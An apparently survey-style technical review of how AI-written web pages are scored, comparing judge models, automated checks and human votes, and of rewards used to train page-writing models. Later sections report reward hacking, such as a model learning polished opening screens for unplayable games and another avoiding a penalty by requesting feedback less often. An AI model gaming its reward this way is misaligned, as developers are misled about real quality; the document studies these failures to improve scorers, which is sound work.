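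Both agents scored below average on performance. Liu and colleagues explain that agents fetch material from the internet and build more complex pages, which load more slowly. MiniMax Agent's overall score was also lower than that of MiniMax-M2, the model it is based on, and its lower performance score accounts for about half of that gap. A visitor might still prefer the richer page even if it loads more slowly.

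Details of the scoring can greatly change a model's rank. GPT-5-Codex-High wrote few comments, which lowered its score by about 7 points, even though visitors to a web page never see the comments. Without the comment metric, the model would rank third instead of ninth.

Missing scores also affect the combined score, because a metric's average leaves out pages it cannot score. MiniMax Agent got about 3.5 of its 4.43 total points from only 25 pages, the ones with pictures or videos that the media-quality metric could score.

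### Whether the total reflects human preference

The survey is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim that their weights reflect real users' priorities. Of 899 responses, Liu and colleagues kept the 141 that took more than two minutes, and everyone who answered worked for the same company.

More importantly, the respondents ranked criteria by name and one-line description, such as "whether the webpage code is easy to read and modify", without looking at any pages. People may value readable code in principle and still ignore it when they choose between two pages. Visual quality came last in the survey, but it can still decide a vote. One WebCraftBench voter preferred a polished page that crashed to a plainer one that worked.

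The metrics also measure less than their descriptions imply. Respondents gave the highest weight to whether the page's functions are "implemented according to your specifications". The benchmark applies that weight to the verdict of a judge model that reads the code but never uses the page. Liu and colleagues warn in the WebCraftBench paper that benchmarks of this kind, including WebCoderBench, may credit features that users cannot reach.

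The Borda count also limits what people can express, because somebody who cares ten times as much about function as about comments can only rank function above comments. Even if everyone had ranked the same group first, it would have received 8 of every 36 points, or 22.2%. The actual weights all lie between 9.0% and 13.8%, close to the 11.1% that each of nine equal groups would get. Recalculating the totals with equal group weights leaves the first two places unchanged and moves no model or agent by more than two places. The survey therefore had little effect on the ranking, much less than the choice of metrics and groups.

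A better survey would have people choose between whole pages and derive the weights from their choices. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) proposes conjoint analysis, a method of this kind. People compare options that differ in several qualities at once, and a statistical model estimates how much each quality affected their choices.

The WebCoderBench paper does not compare the benchmark's totals with people's votes on the same pages, which would be the most direct test. Outsiders cannot easily make this comparison because neither the requests nor the scoring code is public. Liu and colleagues cite legal constraints and say that secrecy also makes the benchmark harder to game. They plan to release a separate batch of requests.

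### The sample page

This table shows which signal catches which fault on the sample to-do list.

| Signal | (a) Dead Delete button | (b) Pale labels | (c) Export error | (d) 2 MB photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid render | no | no | no | no |
| Console errors on load | no | no | no | no |
| Console errors after clicks | no | no | yes | no |
| Linters | no | no | yes, with `no-undef` on | no |
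| Lighthouse performance | no | no | no | yes, on a simulated slow network |
| Lighthouse best practices | no | no | no | no |
| Accessibility audit | no | yes | no | no |
| Interaction tests | yes | no | yes, if they check the saved file | no |

Interaction tests, an accessibility audit and a performance audit are enough to catch all four. Many scorers leave out the interaction tests because of the resources they require. Suppose one such scorer averages console errors on load, lint, performance and accessibility. The first two scores are 100 and 33, as before. Assume round figures of 80 for performance and 95 for accessibility.

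Now suppose a model repairs both buttons but leaves two unused variables. If the linter reports unused variables, two findings in 300 lines lower the lint score to 0, and nothing else changes.

| Signal | Original page | Repaired page |
|---|---|---|
| Console errors on load | 100 | 100 |
| Lint | 33 | 0 |
| Performance | 80 | 80 |
| Accessibility | 95 | 95 |
| Mean | 77 | 69 |
| Mean with a gate on interaction tests | 0 | 69 |

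The page with two broken buttons scores 8 points higher than the repaired page. The assumed figures don't affect the order. With the 75 and 93 from the earlier calculations, the means are 75 for the broken page and 67 for the repaired one. No weighting can put the repaired page ahead, because the pages tie on three signals and the broken page scores higher on the fourth, lint. Ignoring lint would only produce a tie. The harmonic mean widens the gap because very low scores pull it down sharply. If the scorer replaces the repaired page's lint score of 0 with 1 out of 100, the broken page gets 63 and the repaired page gets 4.

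A gate on the interaction tests reverses the order, because the original page fails the tests for Delete and Export and its total drops to zero. A weighted sum can also reverse it if the tests are included as a fifth signal. Suppose the four tests are adding a task, ticking it off, deleting it and exporting the list. The original page passes two and scores 50, and the repaired page scores 100. If all five signals count equally, the repaired page scores 75 overall and the original 72. The repaired page stays ahead as long as the tests carry more than a seventh of the total weight and the other four signals share the rest equally.

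## How well the scores agree with human judgement

A combined score can rank a page with two broken buttons above the repaired version, so scorers need to be tested against human judgement. The test can compare individual verdicts, such as which of two pages is better, or the rankings of models that come from averaging many verdicts. A scorer can disagree with people on many individual verdicts and still rank models much as they do.

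### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation in one example

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTAVE*, had language models write complete browser games and checked each game against ten requirements. One requirement might be that enemies start using a route that opens when a wall falls. The judge model, GPT-6 Astra, read only the source code and never ran a game. For 67 of the games, a person played the game and judged some of the same requirements. After removing the cases that the person could not decide, 241 requirements have two verdicts:

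| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: satisfied | 102 | 81 | 183 |
| Person: not satisfied | 11 | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 113 | 128 | 241 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts match, here (102 + 47) ÷ 241 = 61.8%. This figure is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how common each verdict is. People accepted 75.9% of the requirements, so a program that passed every requirement would have had an agreement rate of 75.9%.

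Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement (0.618), and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but had the same pass rates as before. People passed 75.9% of the requirements and the judge passed 46.9%. By chance, both would pass 0.759 × 0.469 = 35.6% of them and both would fail 0.241 × 0.531 = 12.8%, so *p*ₑ is 0.484. Kappa is then (0.618 − 0.484) ÷ 0.516 = 0.26. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the program that passes everything gets 0.

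The judge's strictness explains some of the shortfall. It passed 46.9% of the requirements, so even if all of those had also satisfied the players, judge and players would have agreed on at most 171 of the 241 cases, with a kappa of at most 0.44.

The table also shows that the judge's passes were more reliable than its fails. People agreed with 102 of its 113 passes (90%) but with only 47 of its 128 fails (37%). A developer who used the fails as a repair list would mostly work on features that already worked for players. The code-reading models in the WebDevJudge-Unit tests made the opposite error, passing many broken features. The rules in OCTAVE may explain the difference. They require the judge to trace each behaviour through the code from input to output, to fail a whole requirement if any part of it fails, and to fail a game on everything if it seems unable to run.

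Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. If no models tie, the formula is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Li and colleagues applied it to the eight models with at least 20 paired verdicts:

| Model | Verdicts | Passed by people | Passed by the judge | Ranks (people, judge) |
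|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 94.1% | 61.8% | 1, 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 90.3% | 58.1% | 2, 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 33 | 84.8% | 60.6% | 3, 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 83.3% | 50.0% | 4, 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22 | 81.8% | 40.9% | 5, 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 80.0% | 48.0% | 6, 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 33 | 57.6% | 33.3% | 7, 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28 | 42.9% | 32.1% | 8, 8 |

Four models differ by one place each, so Σ*d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 1 − 24 ÷ 504 = 0.95.

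A judge that is wrong 38% of the time can still rank models in nearly the right order if its error rates are similar for every model. In the table of 241 verdicts, the judge passed 56% of what people accepted and 19% of what they rejected. If those rates held for every model, the judge would give a score of about 52% to a model that satisfied people on 90% of requirements, and about 41% to one that satisfied them on 60%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 11, but the order would stay the same. The order can change when error rates differ between models, as happened with DeepSeek-R1 in FrontendBench.

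The 0.95 correlation shows that people and the judge put the models in much the same order on the same small samples, but it is weak evidence that people would agree with the full leaderboard. Each model has only 22 to 34 verdicts, and people and the judge assessed the same requirements in the same games, so a model that happened to get easy ones did well with both. Claude Fable 5 came last of the eight models in this sample but third on OCTAVE's full set of stated requirements. Across all eight, the correlation between the people's order in the sample and the judge's order on the full set is only 0.50, though chance could account for much of that drop with so few verdicts per model. The low agreement on single requirements is a good reason not to treat one failed requirement as a bug, or to read the judge's pass rate as the share of features that work.

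### How far people agree with each other

People also disagree about web pages, which limits how well any scorer can match them. WebDevJudge, a 2025 benchmark by Li and colleagues, measures this disagreement using pages from WebDev Arena, a site where visitors enter a request, try two pages by different models and vote for the better one (LMArena, *WebDev Arena*). Two experts judged 100 of these pairs again, using the working pages. In a separate test, two annotators judged 50 pairs with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request.

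| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts and the original voter | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two annotators with a rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |

Without a rubric, the experts rarely preferred opposite pages. In most of their disagreements, one expert preferred a page and another called a tie. A paper can therefore report human agreement of 65% or 91% on the same pages, depending on how it counts ties.

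The rubrics break each request into yes-or-no tests under three headings: what the user wanted, how the page looks and reads, and how it behaves. The test results add up to a score for the page. This leaves less room for personal judgement, which raises agreement. But two people who work through the same list should reach similar totals even if neither would choose the winning page for themselves. The 92% is therefore a good measure of how consistently people can apply a standard, but weaker evidence that the standard reflects what users want.

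Rubrics written by a language model gave almost the same agreement (90.0%), so the researchers used them to label all 654 pairs in the benchmark. Because 109 of the labels are ties, a scorer that never declares a tie can agree with at most 545 (83.3%). One that always picks the same side would agree with about 42%, below the usual 50% baseline, which applies only to test sets without ties.

The low agreement with the original voters means that a scorer that matches experts may not predict public votes. The experts may have tested the pages more carefully, or the voters may have cared about different things.

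### Judge models against experts in 2025

In WebDevJudge, the best judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the expert labels on 70.34% of the pairs, while people who made the same comparisons agreed on 84.56%. Several other models scored between 65% and 70%, and larger models did not do much better than medium-sized ones.

GPT-4.1 agreed with human judgement most often when it looked at both pages together. When it scored each page separately and the researchers compared the two scores, agreement fell to 60.86%. Benchmarks and training rewards usually score pages one at a time, so the lower figure is often the relevant one. For separate scoring, rubrics with yes-or-no tests worked much better than five-point scales. It is probably easier to decide whether a page has a search box than whether its interactivity deserves a 3 or a 4.

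The researchers also varied what GPT-4.1 saw when it compared two pages:

| Material given to GPT-4.1 | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| screenshots only | 60.55% |
| code only | 69.57% |
| code and screenshots | 70.34% |

Adding screenshots to the code changed the result by less than one percentage point, or about five pairs. The screenshots showed only the first view of each page, not what happened after a click. An agent that operated the pages with the rubrics as its test plan did no better, at 60.55%, because errors in planning, clicking and interpreting the results added up.

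The agreement rate can hide a bias caused by the order of the pages. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two pages and asked for a verdict without criteria, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer for only 83.3% of pairs. In another 15.8%, it favoured whichever page came second. Yet its agreement rate changed by 0.3 points, because the better page came first about as often as second. If a benchmark always put the new model's page second, this bias would unfairly favour that model.

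The test set excludes pages that did not deploy and pages that a model flagged as blank or visibly broken. Choosing between a working page and a blank one is easy, so agreement on unfiltered votes would probably be higher. The judge models are also no longer current, so 70% is not a limit on what such models can do.

### Human agreement in 2026

Among the newer studies, WebCraftBench had the highest agreement on pairs, with scores that matched people's preferences 85.3% of the time. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is newer than WebDevJudge's judges and had a record of an agent using each application. The human votes were also cleaner than WebDev Arena's, because six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered careless. The study does not separate these effects, so the gain over WebDevJudge cannot be attributed entirely to the better judge.

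Liu and colleagues compared WebCraftBench's ranking of 17 models with the ranking from Code Arena, LMArena's newer voting site for web applications, and found a rank correlation of 0.89. This is stronger evidence than OCTAVE's 0.95 because it covers more models and the two rankings use different requests and pages. Both rankings placed the same groups of models at the top, in the middle and at the bottom, but the order within the groups differed.

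The researchers also replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, and 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept their order. The ranking therefore depends little on which of the two is the judge, but this is not evidence that it matches human judgement, because both judges could share biases that people don't have.

*Cookie-Bench* reports much lower agreement. Human raters ranked the pages that four models had made for each of 132 requests, which gives 792 pairs. The full method, with screenshots, video and an agent using the page, agreed with them on 61.6% of the pairs. Versions of the method with less evidence did worse:

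| Evidence given to the judge | Interactive pages | Static pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| source code only | 55.1% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| code and one screenshot | 56.4% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| full method | 61.0% | 63.0% | 61.6% |

Letting the judge see and operate the page raised agreement by 7.8 points over having it read the code, whereas the agent in WebDevJudge produced no such gain. Timing mattered even more, with agreement falling from 61.6% to 40.6% when the judge gave scores after each step instead of at the end. The 61.6% is not directly comparable with WebDevJudge's 70% because the pages, the raters and the number of ties differ.

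In a pilot study, the *Cookie-Bench* raters found it easier to say which page was better than to score one. The researchers therefore used rankings for overall quality but kept separate scores for function and appearance. Agreement on those two was lower, at 52.9% and 54.6%, possibly in part because scoring was harder for the raters.

Agreement tends to be higher when the task is to copy an existing page, which gives people and software something fixed to compare with. *LongWebBench* asks models to rebuild long web pages from screenshots. On 100 rebuilt pages, the automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the average rating of three people. One part of that score mixes a judge model's rating with a measure of image similarity, and the researchers chose the mix that agreed best with people. If they used the same ratings to choose the mix and to test it, the 0.87 is somewhat too high.

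The *LongWebBench* agents that operate the pages agreed with people on 89.45% of 455 interaction steps. As with OCTAVE, this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the main experiment, between 60% and 88% of steps succeeded, depending on the model. If the test sample came mostly from the strongest models, a program that passed every step would have agreed with people almost as often.

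In *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models recreated animated pages from videos, and a program rather than a judge model scored the results. It compared a recording of each copy with the original on four measures of appearance, such as text and colour, and four of animation, such as the position and speed of each moving element. For 50 pages, five annotators watched the original and two copies without knowing which model had made each copy, and the majority preference counted. This produced 400 comparisons, each between one of eight models and the same baseline model. The difference between the two copies' scores had a rank correlation with human preference of 0.67 to 0.74, depending on the measure, with speed having the lowest correlation.

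The eight models ranged from one that beat the baseline on more than 90% of pages to some that usually lost. A range this wide makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Distinguishing two models of similar quality would be a harder test.

Similarity measures are much less useful when there is no picture to copy. *FullFront* (2025) compared human experts' rankings of code-writing models with the rankings from two such measures, based on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. The correlations were good when the code-writing models worked from images but fell to 0.31 and 0.37 when they worked from a text description.

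Judge models can be poor at rating fine visual detail, even when the page is meant to copy a design. In *WebMMU* (2025), models turned sketches of pages into code, and a judge model rated the results. On 100 examples, the rank correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment. Anyone building a scorer that reports a separate number for each visual quality should therefore test each number against human ratings.

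### Console errors, lint findings and Lighthouse against human votes

All the evidence so far concerns judge models, agents or similarity to an original. No published study appears to compare console errors, lint findings or Lighthouse scores directly with people's votes on the same pages. The evidence that these signals predict what people prefer is thin and indirect.

The closest link between automated checks and human judgement comes from WebDev Arena, where voters can reject both pages and do so in 18% of votes. LMArena attributes many of these votes to missing libraries, code that does not compile and faulty handling of the page's state. A build check would catch most faults of the first two kinds, which supports using a failed build as a gate. State faults often produce no error message. LMArena does not report how many rejected pages had each fault, or how many pages with errors still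 won their votes. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, voters see applications even when they contain errors, so the site could provide these figures.

Liu and colleagues tested WebCoderBench, which uses browser rendering, linters and audit tools, by inspecting 50 results by hand for each rule-based metric to check that the program worked as intended. They also ran each judge-model metric three times on 50 requests and found that scores varied less between runs than between models. These checks are evidence that the benchmark counts errors correctly and gives stable results, but they don't show that people prefer pages with fewer errors.

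Some results hint that the tools measure different qualities from those people value. *ArtifactsBench* (2025), in which a judge model scores generated pages, ranks o3-mini slightly higher than WebDev Arena's voters do. The paper attributes this to o3-mini's robust, fast and extensible code, which voters may undervalue. In the accessibility study by Huq and colleagues, three blind testers reported the fewest problems on the site where the tools had found the most faulty elements. Jiang and colleagues compared WebGen-R1's training reward with developers' ratings, but the reward includes a judge model's assessment of the screenshots, so the comparison cannot isolate the console log's contribution.

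The data for a direct study already exist. The WebDev Arena collection that Li and colleagues used contains 10,501 requests, each with the code of both pages and the visitor's vote. A researcher could render every page, run the tools and fit a model of this form:

log-odds that page A wins = *b*₁ × (difference in console errors) + *b*₂ × (difference in lint findings) + *b*₃ × (difference in Lighthouse score)

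Each coefficient would estimate how much one signal matters when the others are equal. The model should also include page length, since longer pages tend to have more features and more findings.

A study that compares a signal with people's choices between two pages should report how often the signal differs between the pages, as well as how often it agrees with the choice. Suppose console error counts differ in only 20% of pairs, and people prefer the page with fewer errors in 80% of those. If a coin toss decides the other pairs, the agreement rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%. The signal looks almost useless overall, although it is quite reliable when the error counts differ.

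### How to validate a scorer

The cheapest test of a score needs no human raters. The tester copies working pages, adds one known fault to each copy, and counts how often the score drops. The tester then makes harmless changes to the working pages, such as renaming a button from "Add" to "New", and again counts how often the score drops.

The to-do list shows how this works. Take a version with no faults and a scorer that averages console errors on load, lint, Lighthouse performance and accessibility. Assume for simplicity that the faultless page gets 100 on all four and that the linter reports undeclared and unused variables. The earlier calculations then give these results:

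| Single change to the faultless page | Signal that changes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Delete button without code | none | 100 |
| (b) pale labels | accessibility, to 93 | 98 |
| (c) undeclared variable in Export | lint, to 33 | 83 |
| (d) 2 MB photograph | performance, to 75 | 94 |
| two unused variables (harmless) | lint, to 0 | 75 |

The scorer detects three of the four faults, but it deducts more points for the harmless change than for any of the faults. That is enough to reject the scorer before collecting any votes.

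One copy of each fault is too few for a reliable test, because detection may depend on the page. Even with 30 detections out of 30, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The copies should also vary in what causes the fault, since a dead button may have no code, code that fails silently or code that changes the wrong item.

Running the scorer again on the same pages shows how much its scores vary. If the same page's scores vary by 5 points between runs, a 3-point difference between two pages is not meaningful. A judge model that compares pages should be given each pair in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, the scorer can record a tie. Repeating part of the test with a judge from another company helps to reveal a preference for one model family.

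The scores also need to be compared with human judgements. *AnimWeb-Bench* provides a good procedure, in which the models' names are hidden, the order is random, ties are allowed and several people judge every pair. People judging interactive pages need to use them instead of watching a recording. At least two independent judgements per pair are necessary to measure how far people agree with each other. The sample should include pages that failed to build, in the proportion in which they occur, and the report should give results with and without them.

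Some of the pairs can consist of a page and a copy with one planted fault, so that the votes measure how much people mind that fault. For example, if the fault is an oversized photograph and hardly anyone on a fast connection prefers the version with the smaller one, a large penalty for the photograph needs another justification, such as its effect on visitors with slow phones.

Anyone who adjusts the weights or prompts after seeing the human judgements needs a new set of pairs for the final test. Otherwise the agreement rate partly measures how well the scorer fits those particular judgements. The high agreement in FrontendBench has this weakness.

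Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to treat ties. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) tested a judge on 200 WebDev Arena pairs, leaving out those that voters had called ties. Scoring several qualities separately gave 43.3% higher agreement than a single score from 1 to 10. Part of that gain may come from ties in the judge's own scores, since a coarse scale often gives both pages the same number. Suppose a judge gives both pages the same score in 60 of 200 pairs and agrees with voters on 98 of the other 140. Its agreement is 49% if equal scores count as errors and 70% if they are left out.

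Finally, every agreement rate needs an interval. For an agreement rate *p* on *n* independent pairs, the approximate 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 70% agreement on 200 pairs, this gives 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.064, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 64% and 76%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 900 pairs. Applied to the published results, the formula gives:

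| Study | Agreement | Cases | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCTAVE, single requirements | 61.8% | 241 | 6.1 |
| WebDevJudge, two experts with ties | 65.0% | 100 | 9.3 |
| WebDevJudge, best judge model | 70.3% | 654 | 3.5 |
| *Cookie-Bench*, full method | 61.6% | 792 | 3.4 |
| WebCraftBench, full score | 85.3% | 197 | 4.9 |
| *LongWebBench*, interaction steps | 89.5% | 455 | 2.8 |

Some of these margins are too narrow because the cases are not independent. The 792 pairs in *Cookie-Bench* come from only 132 requests, and one confusing request can affect all six of its pairs. Resampling whole requests instead of single pairs gives a more accurate margin.

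When two scorers are compared on the same 200 pairs, only the pairs on which they differ show which scorer is better. Suppose only the new scorer matches the human judgement on 20 pairs, and only the old one does on 10. The new scorer's agreement rate is 5 points higher, but its lead of 10 pairs is smaller than the 95% margin of 1.96 × √30 = 10.7, so the lead could be due to chance.

Rank correlations should also be reported with intervals, whose width depends on the number of models. A correlation of 0.95 across eight models is compatible with true values from roughly 0.7 to 0.99, even if each model's score is exact. For WebCraftBench's correlation of 0.89 across 17 models, the range is about 0.7 to 0.96.

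The human ranking is uncertain. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) gives a margin of error for every model. The leader had a rating of 1512 ± 11 from 4,564 votes, and the runner-up had 1480 ± 17 from 1,647. On the usual rating scale, a 32-point lead means the leader's page would win about 55% of decided votes. The models in seventh, eighth and ninth place could each have ranked anywhere from seventh to thirteenth, so a scorer that puts them in a different order is not necessarily wrong.

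## Training models on these scores

A scorer's agreement with human judgement is measured on a particular set of test pages. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, so the model may soon write pages unlike those in the test. A weakness in the scorer that hardly affected a ranking can then shape what the model learns.

### How training compares several answers

Most of the methods below use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of its group, the answers to the same request:

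advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose four sites for the same request earn 4.2, 3.9, 3.9 and 0, the last because it did not build. Their advantages are 0.69, 0.52, 0.52 and −1.73, so the model mainly learns to avoid failed builds. Later in training, the fourth site builds too and earns 3.6. The advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best site still leads the second by 0.3 points, but the gap between their advantages is about eight times as large. As failures become rare, training depends increasingly on small differences between acceptable pages, which are hard to judge. In WebCraftBench, agreement with people was lowest for pages with close scores.

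If every answer to a request earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request. A lenient judge model can cause this. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes models that write slides and interactive pages for teaching, reports that its judge once gave full marks for scientific correctness to 91% of one model's pages. Stricter instructions cut that to 3%.

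Training also produces far more pages than a benchmark does. Suppose a scorer greatly overrates an odd kind of page that a model writes once in 10,000 attempts. A benchmark with 500 requests would probably not produce one. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write drawings as code and scored 2,048 drawings per step for 500 steps, about a million in all. At that scale, a one-in-10,000 output would appear about 100 times even if it never became more common, and each high reward makes it more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure.

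### The reward in WebGen-R1

In WebGen-R1, Jiang and colleagues generate 16 sites per request and score each one in five steps:

1. Check the source. A site without the required files, commands or structure gets 0, and scoring stops.
2. Build. A site that does not build also gets 0.
3. Judge the screenshots. GPT-4o sees the request and the screenshots and gives a visual score from 0 to 5.
4. Read the logs. A run without errors adds 0.1.
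5. Check the format. The model earns another 0.1 if it put its reasoning inside the required tags.

The highest possible reward is therefore 5.2. Two sites can tie like this:

| Site | Visual score | Error-free run | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logs a console error | 3.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| logs no errors | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

Training favours neither site, even if the error in the first one disables every button.

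The decimals are for illustration, because the judge's instructions describe only whole grades. If GPT-4o keeps to whole grades, a site that gets a 4 for appearance but logs errors always scores higher than a clean site that gets a 3. The bonus then matters only between sites with the same grade, though it can matter a lot there. If all 16 sites get a 4 and have the right format, but half log errors, the clean sites get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if half the sites had earned a 4 and the others a 2.

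The researchers also tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the error and format terms. Larger error weights tended to lower functional success when the format weight was small, and often lowered the visual score and the render ratio too. One possible reason is that a model can avoid errors by attempting less, for example by leaving out a chart or a form, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why examples come first

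The order of training made a larger difference than the weights. The 600 example sites that preceded reinforcement learning came from GPT-4.1. Jiang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without them:

| Training | Valid render ratio | Functional success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.56% | 1.59% |
| examples only | 30.69% | 20.08% |
| reinforcement learning only | 26.82% | 18.23% |
| examples, then reinforcement learning | 95.89% | 29.21% |

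Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model to write code that reproduces pictures. The average pixel error was 23.10 before training, 14.23 after reinforcement learning alone, 8.60 after training on examples alone and 4.42 after both.

The usual explanation, that reinforcement learning needs some good answers to start from because it can only favour answers the model already produces, fits the drawings better than the websites. About 30% of the website model's sites already rendered before training. If every request had the same chance of rendering, nearly all groups of 16 would have contained both successes and failures, and the zero reward for failures should have taught the model to render more often. Some requests were probably much harder than others, but that alone hardly explains why the render ratio fell.

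### How far to trust WebGen-R1's reward

To check the reward, Jiang and colleagues asked three front-end developers to rate 101 generated sites for function and appearance. The reward's correlation with the ratings was 0.762, and its rank correlation was 0.734. This is good evidence that the reward separates better sites from worse ones across a mixed sample, but weaker evidence that it remains accurate among the highest-scoring sites, which training pushes the model to produce.

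GPT-4o also judged the final results. WebGen-R1-7B had the highest visual score of the 16 models compared, 3.94, but this may be partly because it had learned to produce pages that GPT-4o scores highly. The rise in functional success is more convincing because the reward included no interaction tests. However, GPT-4o controlled the browser agent that measured functional success.

### Invalid screenshots and rejected revisions in ReLook

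ReLook, by Li and colleagues, is stricter about rendering. A page gets a reward of zero if any of its three screenshots is invalid. Otherwise, its reward is a judge model's score multiplied by a length factor, which discourages repetition. The factor is 1 for answers of up to 12,000 tokens and falls to 0 at 14,000. During training, the share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80%. The zero-reward rule may not explain the whole increase, because the prompts also told the model to write code that a browser could run.

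ReLook also trains the model to request feedback from a vision-language model and revise its page. Some revisions made the page worse, so the researchers first penalized these. The model learned to request feedback less often, which avoided the penalty without improving its revisions.

They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version, with up to ten attempts per round. This removes the incentive to stop revising. But the rule doesn't require a minimum improvement or a second scoring, so if the judge's scores vary by chance, some accepted revisions will have scored higher by luck without being better.

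### Games that looked good and could not be played

Neither WebGen-R1 nor ReLook operates the page during training. *CogEvol* documents a problem this can cause. Its first reward for interactive pages scored only static renderings. In one run, the developers made games a third of the training batch because games were the model's weakest type, but the score for games fell by 12.1 points. The model had learned to produce attractive opening screens for games that did not work.

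The developers added a measurement of interactivity. In the new reward, each part has a defect score from 0 (no defects) to 1:

reward = 1 − (0.4*V* + 0.3*C* + 0.3*I* + 0.1*T* + 0.1*M*) ÷ 1.2

*V* stands for visual quality, *C* for content, *I* for interactivity, *T* for tablet layout and *M* for phone layout. Judge models rate visual quality and content. For interactivity, a script opens the page in a headless browser, operates its buttons, sliders and menus, and records what changes.

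Many games draw on a canvas, an area that JavaScript paints directly without adding the picture to the DOM. An early version of the script checked only the DOM, so a ticking clock next to an unresponsive canvas counted as a response. The newer version records every drawing instruction. It first records what the page draws without any input, then counts only new kinds of drawing that appear after an action.

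Even with this measurement, an unresponsive page could earn a moderate reward. If *I* is 1 and every other defect score is 0.3, the reward is 0.525, compared with 0.775 for a page that responds fully. The developers therefore added a gate that sets the reward to 0 if none of the controls that the script can operate does anything, if a simulation's canvas stays blank after the start button is pressed, or if a game's only working control never changes the page. The script doesn't count controls that require actions it cannot perform, such as dragging a card to the right place.

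To test the repair, the developers trained again from the same starting model with the same data and schedule. The score for games rose by 5.8 points instead of falling by 12.1. With a larger model of 27 billion parameters, games scored 18.8 after training on the old reward and 57.6 after training on the new one. The old judge had missed most of the damage, recording a drop of 9.7 points where the new measurement showed a drop of about 36.

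These comparisons are strong evidence that the reward caused the collapse. They are weaker evidence of the size of the improvement, because the new reward also marked the final test. The results from outside that test are mixed:

- People tried 24 pages from an earlier build and 30 from the final model. The share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10%, and all eight games in the second round were playable. But the prompts differed, and with so few pages the fall could be due to chance.
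- On EE-Eval, a separate benchmark of interactive explanations, the model trained on the old reward scored 57.96 and the repaired one 57.50. Pages without browser errors rose from 116 to 123 out of 127.

The repair probably helped games much more than other kinds of page.

The developers also compared the scores with human ratings of 128 pages. The judges of visual quality and content alone had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the ratings. Adding the interactivity script, the narrow-screen checks and the gate raised it only to 0.749, even though the change made a large difference in training. WebGen-R1's rank correlation of 0.734 therefore does not rule out similar gaps in its scoring.

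### Rewards from an agent that plays the game

The *CogEvol* developers, like Jiang and colleagues, considered browser agents too slow for training. They estimated that an agent would need at least five minutes to operate one page, whereas their own system scored a batch of 64 pages in about 55 seconds. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did use an agent, but limited it to eight turns per page. A judge model assessed each action while the agent continued with the next, then combined these assessments into a score from 0 to 100.

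They trained a model on 640 requests, mostly for games, and added the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows its accuracy on WebGen-Bench's ordinary websites and its scores for function and appearance on the mini-games in Cookie-Bench.

| Training | Websites: accuracy | Games: function | Games: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.8 | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| agent's score | 52.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
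| plus comparison with a reference page | 56.8 | 58.2 | 82.3 |
| plus more credit for code that ran | 56.9 | 63.2 | 87.5 |

When the agent's score was the only reward, function improved but appearance fell by ten points, as the model simplified its designs and left out features. The reward covered appearance because the judge saw screenshots, but the judge tended to overlook the plainer design when the controls worked better.

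The second addition is a reference page for each request, which GPT-5.5 writes before training. The judge compares the best screenshot of the new page with the best one of the reference, and subtracts up to 100 points if the new page looks clearly worse. A page that looks better gets no bonus. This restored the appearance of the games but lowered the function score by 2.3 points. References from the untrained model itself worked almost as well at first, but several scores declined later in training.

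The last addition changes which parts of the code receive credit. GRPO normally applies a page's advantage equally to everything the model wrote, including code that had no effect on the result. Wang and colleagues record which JavaScript functions run during each successful action and strengthen the positive updates for those functions. With this change, accuracy on websites reached 56% to 57% after about 30 training steps instead of 70.

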